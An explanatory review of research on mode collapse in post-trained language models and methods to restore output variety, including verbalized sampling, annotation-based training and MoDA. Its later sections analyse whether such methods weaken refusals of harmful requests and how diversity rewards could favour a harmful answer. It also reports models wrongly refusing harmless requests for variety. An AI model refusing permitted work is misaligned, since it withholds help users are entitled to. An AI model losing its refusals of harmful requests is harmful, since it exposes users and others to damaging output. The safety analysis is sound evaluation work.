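In the paper's examples, a model was asked five times for a joke about cars, and every joke was that a car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. With verbalized sampling, it produced five different jokes. Three stories generated with an ordinary prompt and beginning "Without a goodbye" were all about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and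 a DJ who collapsed at the turntables.

In the Tulu 3 models after DPO, an ordinary request for a poem kept 23.8 percent of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8 percent. Verbalized sampling had an absolute diversity score of about 30 percent at every stage of post-training, higher than an ordinary request scored even before DPO. The prompt therefore made up for all the diversity lost at DPO and part of what was lost at supervised fine-tuning, but about a third of the base model's diversity was not recovered.

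The score rises with any difference in meaning, so even the 66.8 percent doesn't show that the model was writing the base model's poems again. Two ordinary poems about grief both began with tears falling hot and slow. One of the alternatives had clocks running backward and the sun setting in the east. That may be something the base model would have written, or it may just be what a model produces when asked to be less predictable.

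Verbalized sampling also raised variety in tasks with checkable results. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the models gave a wider range of correct answers, and nearly all their answers were still correct. In another test, models played people being urged to donate to the charity Save the Children. With verbalized sampling, the amounts they gave were closer to those of the real participants. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on the human conversations.

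The main drawback is the extra computation, since five stories take about five times as much text as one. The user also has to wait for them. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for too many answers in one reply lowers their quality, so they mostly asked for five.

Quality can fall even when the prompt asks for five texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which graded the texts, gave lower marks to those from the standard version of the prompt than to those from ordinary requests. Smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more quality than the larger GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. The larger models wrote better texts when the prompt also told them to think step by step or asked for further batches in the same conversation.

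Users can combine the method with a higher temperature where the provider allows one. They can also adjust the variety through the prompt, since requesting lower probabilities made answers more varied.

### Lists without probabilities

The useful comparison is with a prompt for a plain list, such as "give me five jokes", because people have long been able to write one. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with 30 raters and 90 pairs for each kind of writing.

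| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list achieved 93 percent of the gain for jokes, about a third for poems and almost none for stories. Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that the method improves human ratings by 25.7 percent, but this figure matches only the result for poems. Based on the table, the improvement over an ordinary request is about 12 percent for stories and 64 percent for jokes.

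Plain lists also did well in a test of practical value. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition math questions, and the researchers trained small Qwen models on the questions and worked solutions. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8 percent on three math tests. Training on the repetitive questions produced by ordinary requests lowered the average to 30.6 percent, while questions from lists raised it to 34.3 percent and questions from lists with probabilities raised it to 36.1 percent. The list alone accounted for two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary requests.

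The theory may not fully explain why asking for probabilities helps. In theory, it helps because someone then draws answers according to those probabilities. But for the questions with many correct answers, Zhang and colleagues counted the answers the models gave and ignored the probabilities, and they appear to have done the same with the poems, stories and jokes. The request for probabilities must therefore have changed what the models wrote. Asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" also raised diversity, so perhaps any wording that makes a model treat its answers as a sample has some of this effect.

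A separate comparison suggests that lists can recover only some of the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on stories beginning "Once upon a time". One prompt asked the model to brainstorm ideas and then write a story from them. Another asked for up to 32 different stories in one conversation. The long lists gave more variety than ordinary requests, but none of the prompts made a post-trained model as varied as its base model. This agrees with the Tulu 3 result, where prompting recovered much of the variety but not all of it.

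### Evidence that training removes variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Olmo 3 Think models lose variety in their answers because they write out their reasoning first. If every attempt at a story begins with the same plan, the stories will resemble each other even if the model could write different ones. The researchers therefore began each reply with an empty block of reasoning, so that the model went straight to its answer.

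Switching off the models' reasoning left their answers as narrow as before, whether they were tested after supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, with two small exceptions. Variety of meaning rose by 0.025 on instructions with checkable formats, about a sixth of what the models had lost since the base model, and by 0.046 on stories, about a seventh of the loss. Written planning may therefore narrow fiction slightly. Switching off the reasoning also reduced accuracy by 18 percent on elementary math problems and by 32 percent on the short functions of HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that users can't recover variety this way.

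Dierking and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a lost ability, because they asked the models directly for the missing answers. Their experiments with one-sided training, published in October 2026, used multiple-choice questions from CDEval, a dataset built on six cultural dimensions proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each side of each dimension, and kept all questions about work and family for testing.

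With supervised fine-tuning, the models' default answers changed first. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, they chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, though they could still take the other side when told to. Their steerability then declined with further training until they gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction named. Both changes also appeared on the work and family questions, so the models had learned to favor a value and not just a set of answers. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects.

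Suppose someone asks a model whether a woman should take a job abroad or stay near her parents, and tells it to put personal choice first. The model's training has favored family duty, and it still answers that she should stay. Dierking and colleagues call this a "won't" failure if the model can identify taking the job as the answer that puts personal choice first, and a "can't" failure if it can't. By their recognition test, most failures were "can't" failures.

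"Won't" may be too strong a word for the others. When a model recognizes the right answer but gives the wrong one, the test can't distinguish whether it is refusing or whether its training has made one answer so probable that an instruction no longer outweighs it.

The loss was also less complete than the multiple-choice results suggest. Steerability declined later when the models answered in their own words. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in free text, although this ability also declined with more training.

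The recognition training restored most of Llama 3.1's steerability with only a small number of updates, and the gain extended to questions the model hadn't trained on. So little training would probably not have had such a broad effect if the one-sided training had erased the opposing view entirely. More likely, the model was unable to express that view without further training. The repair was only partial. The models could express both views again, but they still gave the trained side by default, so a user who didn't know to ask for the other side wouldn't see it.

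### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

The two papers mostly measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues changed how the model arrived at an answer, but each request still asked for a single answer. Zhang and colleagues expect a collapsed model to keep giving its most typical answer to such a request, with or without written reasoning. The Olmo 3 result is therefore evidence against one remedy, switching off reasoning, but provides little evidence about prompts that ask for several answers at once. Karouzos and colleagues extend their conclusion to everything done at the time of use, which this test doesn't support. Running verbalized sampling on the same 13 models would be a better test.

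Dierking and colleagues did change the request, but they asked for a particular view, such as the case for personal choice, and a model that has lost that view can't substitute another. When a person asks for five jokes, any five good ones will do, so the model can give those it produces most easily. The training also differed. Ordinary post-training probably contains no examples that mark joke D as wrong, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained their models against one side in every example.

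A model can have plenty of unused variety in its jokes and still be unable to represent a viewpoint that its training consistently opposed. The main disagreement is over how much variety remains after ordinary post-training. In the Tulu 3 figures, about two-thirds of the variety in poems was still available after DPO, which contradicts both the claim that training removed it and the claim that prompting fully restores it. Other tasks may differ.

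### Training on answers from the target population

In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues showed that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety in a model's answers, as long as the examples come from the population the model should match. They fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen3.5 families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

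With more than about 3,000 answers, every model's median collision ratio was within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. Three of the models had started well above 1. The improvement also held when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers had played no part in training.

Training on smaller datasets could reduce variety. Qwen3.5-2B started close to human variety, but early in its training on one survey its ratio rose to 2.22, meaning it gave less than half the effective number of answers that people gave. Its variety recovered as the data grew.

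A small sample can cause this. Suppose people tell four jokes equally often, so the probability that two tellings match (the collision probability) is 0.25. If a model copies the proportions in a sample of ten jokes, chance will usually make some jokes too common, and the model's collision probability will average 0.325, or 1.3 times the human one. With 100 jokes, the average ratio is 1.03. A model can also start out too varied. If it tells eight jokes equally often, four of which nobody tells, it starts with a ratio of 0.5 and stays too varied until training removes the extra jokes.

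Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1, so for the four equally common jokes the ratio must be between 0.6 and 1.4. The limit is loose at this divergence, but it shrinks to zero as the model approaches the population, so supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency toward mode collapse.

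Programs written by people gave a similar result. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' output varied more than accepted solutions to 2,647 programming problems, and the two Gemma models' output varied less. After fine-tuning, all four were closer to the human level.

This method teaches the model variety from human answers and doesn't show what variety the model had kept. It also needs thousands of real answers, which exist for surveys and programming contests but rarely for jokes or advice. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, and the study didn't include a later round of preference training, which might narrow the answers again. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that training the collapsed Think model on broader data recovered a median of 40 percent of its lost variety, but DPO, a form of preference training, then removed much of the recovered variety.

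Where developers have no sample of human answers, they could choose the proportions themselves. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty to RLHF when the mix of views in a model's answers departs from a chosen target. In the exact solution, each view's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary RLHF would give two views 95 and 5 percent, the target is an even split and w is 0.5, the shares become about 81 and 19 percent. The penalty changes only how often each view appears. If the model always argues a view in the same way, it will keep doing so.

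During training, one language model identifies the prompts that involve the chosen question, and another rates the position each answer takes on it. The target applies to the answers as a group, so the model being trained needn't change its answer each time someone repeats a question. In two early tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mix of views on one dimension moved closer to its target, while on another dimension the model learned to favor one side.

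### Preserving variety from pretraining

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (May 2026) proposes a method meant to prevent the loss of variety. The method treats what to write about and how to write it as separate decisions. Post-training should improve the second without changing the first.

Before pretraining, a language model reads the training text in pieces and writes a short note for each, such as "topic: family relationships" or "action: departure". The new model then learns to predict each note and the text that follows it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same format, with a note between the request and the answer, but the notes don't count toward the training loss, so the model learns to write a good answer for a given note without being rewarded for preferring some notes to others. When someone asks for a story, the model might first write "location: Baghdad" and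 then tell a story set there. Software can hide the note from the user.

The next table shows the average entropy of eight features of the stories, such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Training with notes | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
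| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The paper's headline result, a sixfold reduction in lost diversity, comes from the largest model. The smaller models did less well, but still far better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests were about the same with either method, averaging 62.3 and 62.4 percent for the largest models.

Both parts of the method are necessary. When the largest model skipped the notes and answered directly, its entropy fell to 7.01, barely higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding notes only at the fine-tuning stage helped little, so developers can't use the method to repair a model they have already pretrained.

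Writing the notes also takes a lot of computation. Notes for about 60 billion tokens of text took roughly three days on a machine with eight GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest of these models. Developers can reuse the notes for models of any size, but large models train on far more text. Olmo 3's base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and at the same rate, writing notes for that much text would take one such machine most of a year.

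### Rewarding different answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduced MoDA in September 2026. MoDA uses reinforcement learning to train an existing model to give different answers under six numbered roles. The system prompt is only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on.

For each training prompt, the model answers once in every role, and a reward model grades the six answers. Good answers earn a reward for quality. They also earn a reward for diversity, but only if their grade reaches a threshold based on five answers the original model gave to the same prompt. Without the threshold, the model could collect the diversity reward by writing nonsense or switching languages.

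Each answer's diversity reward depends on its similarity to the closest of the other five answers. A similarity of 0.9 earns 0.05, and a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.40. If two roles tell the same joke, neither earns any diversity reward, however unusual the other four jokes are. The reward therefore encourages each role to give an answer unlike any of the others.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on 10,000 prompts. When they asked it 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. On open-ended questions outside its training set, its diversity score with written reasoning turned off rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Much of this gain came from training, because the trained model's diversity was 77 percent higher than the original model's when both had the same role numbers in their prompts.

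Average accuracy on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9 to 73.2 percent, which is surprising for a method designed to add variety. Most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the original model had done poorly. Accuracy on elementary math problems rose only from 84.5 to 86.7 percent.

The results were uneven. On a task that asked for ideas for future scientific papers, diversity hardly changed, at 0.18 compared with 0.16, and quality fell slightly. With written reasoning turned on, diversity on the open-ended questions rose to 0.91, which implies an average similarity of about 0.09 between answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues, using a different embedding model, found roughly the same similarity between answers to unrelated questions. On NoveltyBench, quality with reasoning turned on fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so some of the added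 variety was probably not useful.

One printed example shows a subtler kind of repetition. The prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in their titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

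The variety also depends on assigning the model a role number. Without one, the model gives a single standard answer, as the designers intended for factual questions. An application that needs variety has to assign the roles itself, and a person who just asks for a joke will probably still get a typical one.

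## Whether asking for variety weakens refusals

A prompt or training method that brings back unusual jokes might also bring back prohibited answers, because post-training has made both unlikely. Zhang and colleagues tested this for verbalized sampling and found that models refused harmful requests almost as often as they did without it. There is no comparable result for two of the 2026 methods that restore variety through training.

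### Harmful requests with and without verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues worried that their prompt might act as a jailbreak even when nobody intended one. In their theory, asking for several answers with probabilities brings a model's output closer to that of its base model, which was not trained to refuse.

Another of their experiments shows why the concern was reasonable. They asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to 50 elementary math problems, to use as negative training examples. With an ordinary request, only 34 percent of the solutions were wrong. Asking for a plain list raised the share to 65 percent, and verbalized sampling raised it to 74 percent, or 89 percent when the prompt also told the model to think step by step. This wasn't a jailbreak, because no rule forbids giving wrong solutions on request. But the prompt overcame a strong trained habit of answering correctly,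 and refusing is also a strong trained habit.

The safety test measured how often six models refused a set of 353 harmful requests. The rates in the table are averages over the six models, and the last column converts them into a number of requests.

| Prompt | Refusal rate | Requests not refused, out of 353 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 98.22% | 6.3 |
| Plain list | 97.20% | 9.9 |
| Verbalized sampling, three variants | 97.45–97.91% | 7.4–9.0 |

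The plain list had the lowest refusal rate, so asking for probabilities can't explain the small drop. If the drop is real, it probably comes from asking for several answers at once.

With verbalized sampling, the models still refused, but in more varied words. This resembles the optimistic case in the example of the mayor's phone number, where asking for variety made the refusals more varied without making the personal number more likely to appear.

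### Why jokes can return without prohibited answers

The result is compatible with the theory behind verbalized sampling. A prompt that restored the base model's whole distribution should also have brought back many prohibited answers, but Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns answers of equal quality, and safety training marks a prohibited answer as worse than a refusal.

Under the exact solution of RLHF, that difference in reward can strongly suppress an answer. Suppose a base model gives out the mayor's number 70 percent of the time and refuses 30 percent of the time, and that refusing earns a reward 1 point higher. With a β of 0.1 and no typicality bias, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 22,000, and the probability of giving out the number falls to about 0.01 percent. A prompt that removed only the effect of typicality bias would restore the probability of joke D but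 would not change the probability of giving out the number.

This explains how refusals could survive, but it doesn't prove that they will. The math experiment shows that asking for several answers can affect more than the choice among equally rated answers, because GPT-4.1's training had surely not rated right and wrong solutions equally. Safety training didn't discourage that change, since the model was following a legitimate instruction. It did discourage answering the harmful requests, and the refusal rates suggest that its effect was nearly always stronger than that of asking for several answers.

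### What the refusal rates leave open

The differences in the table fall within the spreads Zhang and colleagues report with their averages, so the test can't distinguish a small weakening from none. It does make a large average effect unlikely for these models, which supports the abstract's claim that the method doesn't sacrifice safety, at least on average.

An average over six models can hide one that behaves differently, and Zhang and colleagues don't give refusal rates for each model. Suppose all six models refused 98.22 percent of the requests without verbalized sampling, and five kept that rate with it. The sixth could have fallen to 93.6 percent, and the average would still be 97.45 percent, the lowest of the three variants. That model would have failed to refuse about 23 of the 353 requests instead of 6, which a company deploying it would need to know.

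The researchers don't specify how they counted replies with several answers, which also affects what the rates mean. A reply with four refusals and one prohibited answer is 80 percent refusals, but it still gives the user the prohibited answer. If the 97.45 percent refusal rate counts individual answers, then 2.55 percent of answers were not refusals. With five answers per request, the share of requests with at least one non-refusal could range from 2.55 percent, if non-refusals always came five to a reply, to 12.75 percent, if no reply had more than one.

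If each answer failed independently of the others, 12.1 percent of the requests, or about 43 out of 353, would get at least one unrefused answer. But asking for one answer five times also gives five chances, and at the ordinary failure rate of 1.78 percent, 8.6 percent of the requests would get at least one. The fair comparison is between 12.1 and 8.6 percent, because the difference between 12.1 and 1.78 percent comes mostly from having five answers instead of one.

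The real figure is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster on particular requests. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which estimates refusal probabilities one prompt at a time, starts from a weak assumption that a model will refuse a given prompt either almost always or almost never. Larsen's experiment with repeated harmful prompts suggests this is true of most prompts but not all, so some requests would still produce both refusals and other answers.

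The count might also have been per request, with a single prohibited answer enough to make the whole reply a failure. The result would then be more reassuring than it looks, because verbalized sampling would have had five chances to fail where the ordinary prompt had one, yet the refusal rate dropped by less than a percentage point. Future tests should report refusal rates both per answer and per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that safety evaluations count the cumulative chance of failure over repeated answers, because one refusal doesn't show that a model will always refuse.

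Varied refusals are also harder to score. A program that searches for stock phrases will miss a refusal in unusual words and record a failure to refuse. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the model appeared to fail on more than twice as many requests when scored by a phrase search as when researchers read the answers. Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent or didn't address the request. This kind of scoring could make a prompt that varies refusals look like a jailbreak when it isn't one.

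The six models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Verbalized sampling added more variety in larger models, so it may have a stronger effect on today's models. Their safety training has also changed, so it is hard to predict whether they would refuse more or less often. Zhang and colleagues also varied how unlikely the requested answers should be, with probability thresholds as low as 0.001, but those experiments covered jokes, poems, stories and questions with many correct answers, so the refusal rates may not apply to prompts that ask only for unlikely answers.

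### Methods that restore variety through training

Further training changes a model's weights, so it could affect refusals in every conversation, while a prompt affects only one. Safety tests therefore matter even more for methods such as MoDA, which trains a model to give different answers under numbered roles. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports results on seven tests of general ability and four tests of varied writing and scientific ideas, but no refusal rates.

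The closest result is for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. With written reasoning turned off, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's score but lowered GLM-4-9B's from 44.8 to 34.5 percent. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, not refusal of harmful requests, and the models were tested without role numbers, so the scores don't cover the setting in which they give varied answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that the method could produce more varied but misleading or unsafe answers, especially in medicine and law. It says that users can leave out the role numbers to return the model to its standard behavior, and that future work could add safeguards for particular fields. But leaving out the role numbers doesn't help someone who wants variety, and a model's keeping its general ability doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse the requests it refused before.

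MoDA's training rule could protect refusals or weaken them. Suppose that during training five roles refuse a harmful request in similar words and the sixth complies. The refusals get almost no diversity reward, while the sixth answer can get a large one if its quality grade reaches the threshold. That threshold depends on how the reward model grades the original model's answers to the same request. If those answers were all refusals and the reward model grades compliance well below them, the sixth role gets no diversity reward. If the reward model grades a fluent harmful answer as highly as a refusal, training will encourage the harmful answer. Testing refusals before and after training would show which happens in practice.

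Annotation-based training, in which a model writes a short note about its answer before the answer itself, might weaken refusals for a different reason. The method is designed to keep fine-tuning from changing what the model chooses to write about, and refusing is partly a choice about what to say. Because fine-tuning doesn't train the notes, the model would have to learn to refuse harmful requests whatever note it had just written. It might learn this well, since the fine-tuning examples can include refusals. But *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* lists contributions to diversity and quality, not safety, and preserving variety in stories isn't evidence that the model refuses reliably.

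### Harmless requests that models refuse

VentureBeat reports that some models make the opposite error, refusing harmless requests for variety because the complex instructions look like an attempted jailbreak. People asking for a joke don't usually specify tags, numerical limits and a sampling rule, so a model trained to be cautious with elaborate prompts may refuse the request because of its form, even though its content is harmless.

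According to VentureBeat, Zhang and colleagues advise putting a refused instruction in the system prompt, and also suggest trying the other formats on the project's GitHub page. Their system prompt plainly describes the model as a helpful assistant that gives five responses to each query, each in separate tags and with a low probability. VentureBeat writes that this typically solves the problem but gives no figures for how often models refuse or how often the change helps. Chat app users may not be able to edit the system prompt.

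These mistaken refusals also make the safety test harder to interpret. If a model refuses a harmful request because the format looks suspicious, the refusal counts as a success, even if the model would also have refused a request for coffee jokes in that format. A few such refusals could offset a real weakening elsewhere and leave the average almost unchanged. The effect can't have been large for most models, because models wrote thousands of poems, stories and jokes in response to the same kind of prompt. Still, giving the six models harmless requests in the same format and counting the refusals would have shown how large it was.

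Mistaken refusals also occur outside verbalized sampling. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* notes that models still commonly refuse too little and too much, despite extensive safety training. Sameness in the training data may contribute to the excessive refusals. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers replaced the stock refusal in a model's training examples with 15 different phrasings, some formal and others brief or sympathetic, and kept the explanation that followed each refusal. Models trained on the varied phrasings answered more of the harmless questions that looked harmful than models trained on the stock phrase. Training on the explanations alone worked even better. The experiment didn't test requests for variety, so these changes may not help a model that mistakes a request for five jokes for an attack.
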